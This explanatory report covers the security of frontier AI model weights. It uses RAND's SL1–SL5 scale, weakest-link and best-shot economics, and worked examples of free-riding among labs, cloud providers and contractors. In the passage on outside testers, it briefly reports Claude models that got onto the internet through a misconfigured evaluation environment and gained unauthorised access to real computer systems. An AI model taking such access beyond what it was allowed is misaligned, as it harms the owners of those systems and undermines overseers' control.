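# Weakest-link problems in securing frontier AI model weights across labs, cloud providers and contractors

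## Model weights, the organisations that hold them and how well they are protected

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that a computer repeatedly adjusts while training the model, and they store what the model has learned. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can have hundreds of billions of weights. Anyone who copies them onto suitable machines can run the model. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and the companies that build them, usually called labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

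The security of model weights depends on others besides the labs. Cloud companies run the models in their data centres, contractors grade the models' answers, outside testers probe them for dangerous abilities, and outside developers wrote much of the software the models run on. Each party decides how much to spend on security, but a thief may need to find a weakness in only one of them. Economists have long studied situations in which one party's safety depends on what others spend, and their models predict fairly definitely who will spend too little.

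### What a thief gets

The research institute RAND (2024) focused on protecting weights because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, an enormous body of text and a good deal of unpublished know-how. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs, but still needs the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which they might be able to work out from the weights, and computers to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), so $1,000 pays for roughly 150 million words.

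The thief also escapes the safeguards. Much of what stops a commercial model from helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is outside the weights, in separate programs called classifiers that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5 generally, with broader blocking, and offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore have the restricted model too.

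Copying weights differs from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers to a large number of questions. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse China-based AI companies of distilling American models. A distiller gets an imitation, has to pay for a training run, and depends on accounts that the lab can close, while a thief with the weights has the original model and doesn't rely on the lab for access.

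A lab cannot recover a stolen copy of its model weights, or disable it the way a company can change a stolen password. Because the original stays in place, the lab may not notice for some time that a copy exists. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports of leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in early 2024. Once a model is public, guarding the remaining copies achieves nothing, so one careless holder can waste what all the others spent on keeping it secret.

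A stolen model loses commercial value as newer models appear, but it keeps all the abilities it had when it was stolen. The best model of 2024, for example, is unremarkable in 2026.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which helps defenders because a transfer that large is easier to spot or throttle than the theft of a short document. The model's architecture lacks this protection because an engineer can memorise it.

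### Who has the weights and who can get at them

An organisation counts as a holder if it has a copy of the weights or runs systems from which someone could reach a copy. A party involved in the training infrastructure (the computers, code, data and software tools with which a lab trains its models) might also change what a model learns without taking a copy of it. The table shows the risks of theft and tampering for the main parties.

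| Party | Examples | Has a copy? | Could reach one? | Could alter training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud and data-centre operators | Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Yes, where they run the model | Yes | Yes, where training takes place on their machines |
| Chip and server makers | Nvidia, AMD, Dell, Supermicro | No | Only through a flaw or hidden function in the equipment | In principle, by the same route |
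| Data-labelling contractors | Scale AI, Surge AI | No | Not in normal work; they use the model through a platform | Yes, since the lab trains on their answers |
| Outside testers | METR, UK AI Security Institute | Not normally | Only if they work inside the lab's systems | Not normally |
| Open-source projects | PyTorch, Linux | No | Yes, if harmful code gets into a program the lab runs | Yes, by the same route |

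Normally, only the labs and the operators of their machines have copies of the weights. A much larger group could gain access to a copy or interfere with training, and most of its members would probably not describe themselves as having a security role.

Inside a lab, much of the risk to model weights comes from the people who work there. RAND's interviewees disagreed about a lot but broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Citing the Financial Times, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for roles that watch its own staff. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that people seek jobs there under false identities and that foreign states might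 pressure employees.

A cloud company that serves a lab's model has the weights on its disks and in the memory of its chips. The lab can encrypt the stored file and limit who logs in, but the cloud company controls the building, the network and often the lowest layers of software. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says theft is getting harder to prevent partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity.

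Some of the security work that cloud providers used to do is moving to the labs. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres, and the security of the platforms that run in them, to the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It said it did so because it is building its own data centres and using more "bare-metal" machines, which run without a cloud provider's usual layer of software.

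Nvidia doesn't need access to a lab's weights, but many of the labs' machines process them on its chips. A flaw in a widely used chip, or in its built-in software, would affect many holders at once. The same is true of widely used open-source software. Researchers write most of their models in a few free programming toolkits, such as PyTorch, and a lab's code also relies on many smaller packages, some of them maintained by volunteers. Each package runs with the same permissions as the program that uses it.

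Data-labelling contractors write and grade sample answers. They don't hold the weights, but they can directly influence a model's behaviour because labs train on their work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors also exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work, though the company says they never accessed any weights.

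Labs invite testers to look for problems and often switch off safeguards so that they can find them. Some testers also work inside a lab's systems. Early in 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal AI use, and found several new weaknesses. A tester's carelessness can do damage even if no weights leak. A misconfigured environment at one outside evaluator let Claude models onto the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

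### RAND's scale

When people in the field say how well a lab protects its weights, they nearly always use the scale from RAND's 2024 report. Its authors interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and drew up a list of 38 attack vectors, meaning ways in which an attacker could get closer to the weights. The list falls into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
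- misusing login credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- getting round that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, distillation among them
- reaching isolated networks or listening in on signals
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates

Attackers have already used the great majority of these attack methods in the real world. RAND highlights that a strong defence against one group of methods does not protect an organisation from the others.

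*Securing AI Model Weights* defines five classes of attacker by resources and skill, each able to do everything the class below it can do. A security level (SL) is the protection a lab needs to keep out the corresponding class.

| Level | Attackers it should keep out |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
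| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

An average technology company with the usual off-the-shelf protections is at SL1. The experts scored each of the 38 attack vectors from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to succeed against such a company in a single operation by each class of attacker. They rated eight of the vectors as probably infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for states, which accounts for some of the difference between SL3 and SL4.

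Because the score applies to a single operation, a low score is less reassuring for a lab that many groups want to steal from. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With twenty attempts at 5 per cent each, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

The scores are more reliable for ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers, where experts largely agreed. Their answers varied a great deal on physical intrusion, human intelligence, attacks through suppliers and what the strongest states can do. The disagreement about suppliers makes the scores less useful for assessing shared security. RAND thought its assessments were more likely to understate the threat than overstate it, because the most advanced operations tend to stay secret for years.

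The scale is also limited to the copying of weights. RAND left the poisoning of training data out of its list, so a high level gives no assurance about the last column of the table of parties. RAND also wrote its benchmarks for labs to apply to themselves. Its report treats suppliers as routes by which an attacker can reach the lab, and does not consider their budgets or their reasons for spending more or less on security.

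### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, a level at which a lab can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), and Reuters said that it could not verify the story independently. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3.

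Anthropic disputed the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection has some merit, because an outsider cannot see most of the controls that separate one level from the next and could overestimate or underestimate the company's security.

But Anthropic's own August risk report supports much the same conclusion. It said the company's current protections, called ASL-3, were aimed at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. (ASL-3 belongs to Anthropic's own system of standards and is not the same as RAND's SL3.) The report put two groups out of scope: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine new "zero-days", flaws that a software maker does not yet know about. It added that no frontier developer currently meets the bar of protecting against these groups. RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders such as disgruntled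 employees. Since Anthropic makes no promise about the more sophisticated ones, someone could reasonably place it just below SL3 without seeing its internal systems. The evidence for OpenAI is thinner, consisting of the two unnamed sources, Rosen, and the general remark that no developer meets the higher bar.

Partners of these companies have little other information to rely on. Anthropic's report lists ten controls on access to weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and hardware security keys. In the public version, Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six. It has an obvious reason to do so, since attackers can also read the report. But a cloud provider or customer with only the public version cannot tell how good the lab's defences are.

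Stronger protection would be expensive. Mehta (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen's list of requirements includes cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and reducing employees' access, which could slow the development of new models. Anthropic's experience so far supports her assessment. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two. By October it had built prototypes, largely to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

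### Three ideas from economics

Neuberger assumes that the labs will not do enough if left to themselves. A standard economic case for expecting this rests on three ideas.

A *public good* is something that one person can benefit from without leaving less of it for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A street lamp lights the pavement for everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each household has some reason to hope that its neighbours will buy it. Secrecy works in a similar way among the holders of a set of weights. If Microsoft guards its copy of an OpenAI model more carefully, OpenAI is safer, and so is every other company whose business depends on that model staying secret. Unlike the households, OpenAI and Microsoft have a contract, which can specify who pays for security. But it is much harder to write a contract about care that the other side cannot observe.

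An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. A lab that weighs up a security measure will count the revenue and reputation it could lose itself. It has much less reason to count the losses of a hospital that criminals might attack with the stolen model, particularly if the hospital was never a customer. RAND makes the related point that security decisions a company takes entirely by itself are a problem once its responsibility extends beyond its own finances.

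A *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. Think of a concert at which the whole audience is standing. Everyone would see just as well if they all sat down, and be more comfortable, but anyone who sits down alone sees only backs. So they all stay on their feet. In symbols, let *eᵢ* be the effort of party *i*, let *e₋ᵢ* be the efforts of all the others, and let *uᵢ* be what party *i* gets out of the result. The efforts form a Nash equilibrium if, for every party *i* and every alternative effort *e′*,

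*uᵢ*(*eᵢ*, *e₋ᵢ*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*e′*, *e₋ᵢ*).

An outcome can meet this definition without being a good one. A lab, its cloud provider and its contractors could each choose a security budget that makes sense given what the others spend, and still leave the weights poorly protected.

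## Weakest link, total effort and best shot: which structure fits which part of the chain

The harm from one party's small security budget depends on how it combines with the other parties' budgets. If a lab spends heavily on security and its cloud provider does not, the lab's spending might make up for the provider's neglect or be almost entirely wasted. Economists use the term *aggregation function* for the rule that turns each party's security effort into the security of the whole.

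### Minimum, sum and maximum

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described two alternatives to economists' usual assumption that people's contributions to a public good add up. As Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke against the sea. The water comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so anyone who builds higher than that has wasted the extra work. In the second case, only the largest contribution matters. If several research teams are looking for the same cure, everyone benefits once one team finds it.

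Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies all three rules to computer systems and explains them with city walls. If the builders pool their work on one wall, its strength depends on the sum of their efforts. If the wall's height varies, whether the city holds out depends on the lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters. The table shows the result under each rule when three parties contribute efforts of 2, 5 and 9.

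| Structure | Joint security | Result | Who can raise it by adding one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | min(*e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃) | 2 | Only the party at 2 |
| Total effort | *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ | 16 | Any of them |
| Best shot | max(*e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃) | 9 | Only the party at 9 |

Varian uses a second function to convert this result into the probability that the system holds. That probability rises with joint security, but each further unit adds less than the one before.

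### When every link counts but the worst counts most

The strict minimum and maximum are uncommon in practice, so Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, used softer versions that Richard Cornes had explored in 1993. In the *weaker-link* form, every party's effort counts, but the lowest effort matters most, then the second lowest, and so on. For example, if the island has hills, a higher stretch of dyke might keep some land dry even where a neighbour's stretch is low.

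Arce and Sandler give a numerical example with two parties. If one contributes a unit and the other nothing, each gets a benefit of 2. A second unit from the same party raises the benefit to 3, while a first unit from the other party raises it to 4. Under a strict weakest link, a lone contributor would achieve nothing. Arce and Sandler list virus protection on networked computers as a weaker-link good. The opposite case is *better-shot*, in which the largest effort makes the most difference but smaller ones still help.

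Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, fit the whole range into one formula:

*G* = (*b*₁*g*₁ʳ + *b*₂*g*₂ʳ + … + *b*ₙ*g*ₙʳ)¹ᐟʳ

*G* is joint security, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the parties' efforts, and *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are their weights. The exponent *r* sets how far a strong party can make up for a weak one. At *r* = 1, *G* is the weighted sum of the efforts. As *r* falls towards minus infinity, *G* approaches the lowest effort, and as *r* rises towards plus infinity, it approaches the highest.

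If two parties make efforts of 2 and 8, each weighted one half, joint security is 5 at *r* = 1, 3.2 at *r* = −1 and about 2.1 at *r* = −10. At *r* = −1, one more unit of effort from the weaker party adds 1.16 to joint security, while one more from the stronger party adds 0.07.

### Copies at several holders

When several organisations hold copies of the same weights, securing them is a weakest-link problem, because each copy is complete and a thief needs only one. A lab's protection of its own servers does nothing for the copy on its cloud provider's disks. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, similarly treat an organisation's network as a weakest-link problem, because an intruder who gets in through one weak password or infected computer can often reach the rest.

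The chain can have more links than companies. *Picking AI's brain*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of RAND's attack categories, mentions extra copies of the weights that nobody monitors properly. An engineer who copies a model to a second server for an experiment and forgets to delete the copy has added a link.

Extra copies normally make a system more robust, which may be why the danger they pose to secrecy is easy to overlook. Grossklags and colleagues class censorship-resistant networks as a best-shot case because a document stays available as long as one computer that serves it survives.

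Brooks objects to the island story because an islander can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland side, and stay dry whatever the neighbours do. On his square island with two owners, the more cautious owner would build three sides' length of dyke instead of two. A lab can't protect weights this way once it has handed them to a provider, because a leak there exposes the same secret.

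A lab can decide who gets a copy of its weights. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that only it and Microsoft had the weights of its unreleased models. Others used its most capable models through an API, an interface that returns a model's answers without giving out the weights. A lab that runs a model only in its own data centre restricts copies further, but has to pay for all of the security itself.

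An invented example shows how much one careless holder matters. Suppose five organisations hold the same weights, and let *pᵢ* be the chance that thieves take the copy at holder *i* in a given year. If thefts at different holders are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅).

| Situation | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|
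| Five holders at 2% | 9.6% |
| Four holders at 2%, one at 20% | 26.2% |
| The same, after halving the risk at the four good holders | 23.2% |
| The same, after halving the risk at the bad holder instead | 17.0% |
| The same, after removing the bad holder's copy instead | 7.8% |

Halving the risk at the bad holder lowers the overall risk of theft by 9 percentage points, compared with 3 for halving it at all four good holders. Removing the bad holder's copy lowers the risk more than either, and leaves the weights safer than they would be with five good holders, because there is one fewer copy to steal.

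Most of the difference comes from the size of the bad holder's risk. Cutting that risk from 20 to 19 per cent lowers the total by 0.92 points, and cutting a good holder's risk from 2 to 1 per cent lowers it by 0.75. If each point cost the same to remove, the bad holder would be only slightly better value. A point probably costs less to remove at the bad holder, because a holder at 20 per cent is likely to have skipped some of the cheap, basic precautions that the others have already taken.

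The example is a weaker link, since care at any holder brings some benefit. Under a strict minimum, the four good holders could not reduce the risk below 20 per cent. The strict version better describes a thief who can compare the holders and go straight to the easiest. This differs from a *weakest-target* structure, in which an attack on the least protected party leaves the others unharmed, because here the others lose the same secret.

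The 9.6 per cent figure assumes that the five holders' risks are independent. If each holder's 2 per cent yearly risk came entirely from one flaw in a product they all used, their copies would leak together or not at all, and the yearly risk of any leak would be 2 per cent. Five leaks of the same weights do little more harm than one, so using the same product is a problem for the group only if it makes each holder easier to steal from, or if attackers work harder on it because so many holders use it.

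Extra copies cost defenders even more when attackers have budgets of their own and respond to the defences. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of games of attack and defence, describes a defender with budget *X* and an attacker with budget *Y*, who compete over *n* points. The defender succeeds only by at least matching the attacker at every point, a rule that *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) calls the weakest-link objective. If both sides play as well as they can, the defender's chance of success is

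*X* / (2*nY*) if *X* is less than *nY*, and 1 − *nY* / (2*X*) otherwise.

A defender guarding *n* copies does exactly as well as if it were guarding one copy against an attacker with *n* times the budget. With equal budgets, it succeeds half the time with one copy and a tenth of the time with five. It needs five times the attacker's budget to have even odds with five copies. The game has a single defender who can move money freely between copies. Five separate companies cannot do that, so their real position may be worse.

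### Defences inside one holder

Inside one organisation, defences can be layered so that a thief has to get through all of them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes such a design for SL5 facilities. The design divides the computer systems into strictly separate parts, uses data diodes (devices that let data pass in only one direction), and relies on mathematically verified rules for whatever crosses between the parts. An intruder who takes over one part still has to find a way across the boundary.

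If any of these defences were perfect, the others would be unnecessary, so the structure is much closer to best shot than to weakest link. But several imperfect layers can protect better than the best one alone. Suppose a thief has a 10 per cent chance of getting through each of three layers, and getting through one makes the next no easier. The chance of getting through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, whereas a strict best-shot rule would put it at 10 per cent.

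A lab can protect weights with a single set of barriers because it can keep them on a small number of secured servers. In a later report, RAND considers algorithmic insights, the unpublished know-how that goes into building a model, harder to protect than weights, but not impossible. These insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and can leak through a chat or a visible screen. Each person who understands the method is a separate link, and no single set of barriers surrounds them all.

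### Warnings, shared software and training

Threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking and how, is roughly a best-shot problem. If one lab's security team works out how a group of hackers gets in and tells the other labs, they all benefit, and a less complete account from someone else adds little.

Better-shot is more accurate, because different victims may see different parts of an attack. Arce and Sandler put atmospheric monitoring in the same category. In their better-shot example, one party has contributed one unit and the other none. Another unit from the first party adds 3 to the benefit, while a unit from the second still adds 2.

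*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere. Participants ranked the sharing of threat information and incident reports second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The best-shot structure helps explain the appeal of sharing, since one organisation's discovery can protect many others. But a warning protects only the holders that act on it, so the weights return to a weakest-link structure if one holder ignores it.

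Maintaining open-source software is closer to a total-effort problem. If an engineer at Google fixes a flaw in PyTorch, every lab that installs the new version benefits, regardless of which company paid for the work. More review by anyone leaves fewer flaws for an attacker to find, although reviewers who read the same code will partly duplicate each other's work.

Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, suggest that software testing may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, while a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, who may introduce a flaw however careful the others are. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, more competent programmers. An open-source project that relies on volunteers has less control over who writes its code, so it depends more on people checking that code.

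A saboteur could tamper with training by compromising a single contractor or component, such as a data labelling firm, a small software package or a chip's firmware. This is a weakest-link problem, like protecting copies of the weights, but it has more links because it includes parties that never hold the weights.

Careless labellers are less dangerous than saboteurs. When thousands of people grade a model's answers, some of their mistakes cancel out, so the quality of the labels depends on something like average effort. But a saboteur can choose errors that all push the model in the same direction.

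### Routes and layers together

Varian noted that many systems mix the three structures, and the chain around a model's weights is clearly one of them. A thief can choose among several routes to the weights, and must get through all the layers on the chosen route. Joint security is therefore the minimum, over all routes, of the combined strength of the layers on each route:

*S* = minᵣ *C*(*e*ᵣ₁, *e*ᵣ₂, …)

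Here *e*ᵣ₁, *e*ᵣ₂ and so on are the efforts put into the layers on route *r*, and *C* is the rule that combines them. For a strict best shot, *C* is the maximum. For independent layers, *C* gives a higher value than the maximum, as the three-layer calculation showed.

Imagine three routes to a model. The table gives a thief's chance of getting through the layers on each.

| Route | Chance of passing each layer | Chance of reaching the weights |
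|---|---|---|
| The lab's own network | 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.1% |
| The cloud provider's management system | 20%, 20% | 4% |
| A login that the lab gave to an outside tester | 15% | 15% |

The cloud provider has the weakest individual layers, but the tester's login is the weakest route. A third layer at the cloud provider would not stop a thief who uses the login. A second layer on the login, even one that stopped only half the thieves who reached it, would cut a thief's chance of success by that route to 7.5 per cent. RAND lists 38 attack vectors, which gives a sense of how many routes a defender has to consider, and a real theft might combine several of them.

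*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) models a mixture of this kind. The defender has several networks of targets and fails if it loses any one network. In some networks the attacker needs to win only one target, and in others it must win every target. The model measures the defender's exposure by adding 1 for each target whose loss alone would make the defender fail, and 1/*n* for each network in which the attacker must win all *n* targets.

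Five holders with one layer of defence each have an exposure of 5. If four of them increase to four layers each, exposure falls to 2, and the remaining holder accounts for half of it. Bringing that holder to four layers reduces exposure to 1.25. Adding a fifth layer at each of the other four instead would reduce it only to 1.8.

Kovenock and Roberson then calculate the defender's relative strength by dividing the value the defender places on keeping the system by the value the attacker places on breaking it, and dividing the result by the exposure. At a strength of 1 or less, the defender expects to gain nothing after paying for its defences. At a strength *α* above 1, it expects to keep a share 1 − 1/*α* of the system's value. If the defender values the system twice as much as the attacker does, its strength is 0.4 at an exposure of 5, 1 at an exposure of 2, and 1.6 at an exposure of 1.25.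 It expects a gain only in the last case, equal to 37.5 per cent of the system's value.

### Is a system only as secure as its weakest link?

Security specialists often say that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. Hoepman, in *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, disagrees, arguing that a properly designed system isn't built as a chain. A plane can land safely after one of its engines fails. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock on a house may still set off the alarm, and a hacker who gets past a company's firewall may still run into its network monitoring and antivirus software. Hoepman suggests thinking of security as a wall that attackers shoot at. Occasionally one hole is big enough to crawl through, but usually they need to make several.

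Hoepman is right about the layers on a single route. A lab with one faulty filter has not necessarily lost its model, and the three-layer calculation shows how much a few ordinary defences can achieve together. But a secret stays safe only if every holder keeps it, so a copy at a second holder does not add protection the way a second engine does on a plane that can fly with one.

In another of his examples, the operator of a smart-card payment system can detect a cloned card and blacklist its number, which limits the damage even if the fraud worked at first. A lab cannot disable stolen weights, so defences that take effect only after a theft are worth much less to it.

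Alarms are also of limited use against attacks through suppliers. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models spending on cybersecurity, with a defender who combines warning signals from different parts of its systems. In a supply-chain attack, combining signals helps the defender detect what the intruder does after getting in, but does not prevent the original compromise. A lab might still have time to interrupt a transfer of terabytes of weights, though code meant to tamper with training could already have done so by the time the lab detected it.

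Layers may also fail together, in which case multiplying their separate risks understates the combined risk. This can happen when layers share staff or software. If the same few people approve transfers of the weights and check the records of those transfers, bribing one of them could defeat both controls. Anderson and Moore point out that attackers often exploit a flaw in a system that many firms use. The same can happen within a firm if its firewall and monitoring tools rely on the same package or login service.

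A single administrator account that can switch off every layer can be worse still. Suppose the three layers that each let through 10 per cent of thieves share such an account. If thieves have a 2 per cent chance of taking it over, their overall chance of success rises from 0.1 per cent to 2.1 per cent. Adding a fourth layer under the same account would reduce it only to 2.0 per cent. The account is in effect a separate route with one layer, and someone who counted only the three layers would miss it.

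Requiring two administrators to act together would reduce the risk of theft far more than the fourth layer would. If thieves had a 2 per cent chance of taking over each account, and taking over one did not make the other easier to take over, their overall chance of success would fall to 0.14 per cent. A lab that rents its machines may be unable to make this change alone, because the cloud provider's staff hold some of the accounts that can override its defences.

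## Free-riding and the party with the least at stake

A cloud provider whose staff can override a lab's defences decides for itself how much to spend on guarding those staff accounts. Its decision depends on how much it would lose from a theft, what protection costs, and what it expects the lab and the other partners to do. In Varian's model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort when security depends on the parties' total effort, while the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of security for everyone when it depends on the weakest link.

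### What each party would choose alone

In Varian's model, party *i* gets a value *vᵢ* if the system holds and pays *cᵢ* for each unit of effort *xᵢ*. It chooses its effort to maximise

*vᵢP*(*F*) − *cᵢxᵢ*

where *F* is joint security (the sum, minimum or maximum of the efforts) and *P*(*F*) is the probability that the system holds.

As a worked example, let *P*(*F*) = 1 − exp(−*F*). With no effort, theft is certain, and each unit of joint security removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk. One unit leaves a 37 per cent chance of theft, and two units leave 14 per cent.

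A party acting alone adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it is worth. With this *P*, that happens when *v* exp(−*x*) = *c*, so the party's preferred effort is ln(*v*/*c*) and the chance of theft it accepts is *c*/*v*. Both depend only on the benefit-cost ratio *v*/*c*, so a small firm that can protect itself cheaply may want more security than a large firm that can't.

Labs have a lot to lose. Gekker and colleagues warn that a theft by a major adversary could wipe out years of technological lead. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in a chip's memory, points out that for many AI companies the trained model is the entire product. A competitor with a copy could sell the same service at almost no extra cost. A cloud provider would lose some business and reputation but has many other customers, and a small testing firm might lose one contract.

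The table turns this into an invented example, in millions of dollars. The contractor's staff have logins that lead to the weights.

| Party | Value if secure (*v*) | Cost per unit (*c*) | Ratio (*v*/*c*) | Preferred effort | Chance of theft at that effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 4.61 | 1% |
| Cloud provider | 100 | 5 | 20 | 3.00 | 5% |
| Contractor | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 50% |

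The values count only what the three parties themselves would lose.

### When efforts add up

Under total effort, each party tops up the others' contributions to its own preferred total, or adds nothing if they already reach it. Suppose the cloud provider starts by contributing its preferred 3.00 units. The lab wants a total of 4.61, so it adds 1.61. The total now exceeds the cloud provider's preferred 3.00, so the cloud provider cuts back and the lab makes up the difference. This repeats until the lab supplies all 4.61 units and no party wants to change its contribution. The lab spends $46 million, the other two spend nothing, and the chance of theft is 1 per cent.

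Varian shows that this is the only equilibrium unless two parties tie for the highest ratio. It is pure free-riding, and it wastes money in two ways. The lab stops too early because it ignores the $104 million that the others have at stake. It is also the most expensive of the three at producing security. A single owner of all three businesses would have the contractor do all the work, producing 6.31 units at $2 million each. That would cost $12.6 million and reduce the chance of theft to 0.2 per cent.

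The example is a bit artificial, since a contractor can't literally guard a lab's servers, and it fits maintaining open-source software better. A small specialist firm may well be able to review PyTorch's code more cheaply than a lab's own engineers, but it has far less reason to do so unpaid.

The order in which the parties commit also matters. If the lab can credibly announce first that it will spend nothing, the cloud provider's best reply is to supply 3.00 units itself. The lab then has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its $1,000 million, worth $950 million, at no cost. Doing the work itself would leave it with $944 million after expenses. The lab therefore prefers to spend nothing, and the chance of theft rises from 1 to 5 per cent. Varian advises anyone who wants the most security to have the party with the lower ratio commit first. If the cloud provider goes first here, it commits to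 nothing, and the lab supplies the full 4.61 units.

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the highest-ratio party again doing everything. But this example has a second equilibrium, in which the cloud provider supplies 3.00 units and the lab none. Under total effort, the lab could add 1.61 units for $16 million and gain $40 million in expected value. Under best shot, the lab's effort counts only if it exceeds the cloud provider's, so the lab would have to pay $46 million for all 4.61 units to get the same $40 million, and it therefore supplies nothing. Cornes and Hartley find that better-shot goods, a softer version of best shot, also typically have several equilibria. A lab may therefore settle for a cloud provider's adequate threat intelligence research even though the lab has more reason to pay for better research.

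### When the lowest effort counts

Effort above the lowest level is wasted under a weakest link, so each party matches the lowest effort among the others, up to its own preferred level. The contractor won't go above 0.69, so all three settle there, and thieves succeed half the time. If the lab still spent its preferred 4.61, it would waste $39 million.

Cornes and Hartley prove that, for any number of parties, any lower common level is also an equilibrium, and parties that doubt one another can end up at one of these lower levels. The calculations here use the highest equilibrium, which all the parties prefer. Varian shows that they reach it if they act in turn and each can see what the previous ones did.

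If one owner ran all three businesses, each unit of joint security would cost $17 million, because all three would have to supply it. That security would protect a combined value of $1,104 million. The owner would choose ln(1,104/17), or 4.17, units, and the chance of theft would fall to 1.5 per cent. The next table gives each party's expected value after paying for its own effort, in millions of dollars.

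| Party | Everyone at 0.69 | Everyone at 4.17 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 493.1 | 942.9 | +449.8 |
| Cloud provider | 46.5 | 77.6 | +31.1 |
| Contractor | 0.6 | −4.4 | −5.0 |

The three together go from $540 million to $1,016 million, but the contractor would be spending $8.3 million to protect something worth $4 million to it. Free-riding would be an odd name for its refusal. A free-rider spends less because somebody else's effort already protects it, and in a weakest-link problem nobody else's effort can replace the contractor's. The contractor is as exposed as the others and has decided, reasonably from its point of view, that more protection isn't worth the money.

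Varian shows by the same reasoning that if the parties are identical, the best weakest-link equilibrium is also the best outcome for them as a group. Take three cloud providers, each with a value of 100 and a cost of 5 per unit of security. Each prefers ln(100/5), or 3.00 units. A single owner of all three would choose ln(300/15) units at each, which is also 3.00. Raising joint security by one unit takes a unit from every provider, so combining the three triples both the benefit and the cost. Under total effort, the same providers would reach 3.00 units between them when 4.09 would be best, and would face a 5 per cent chance of theft instead of 1.7 per cent.

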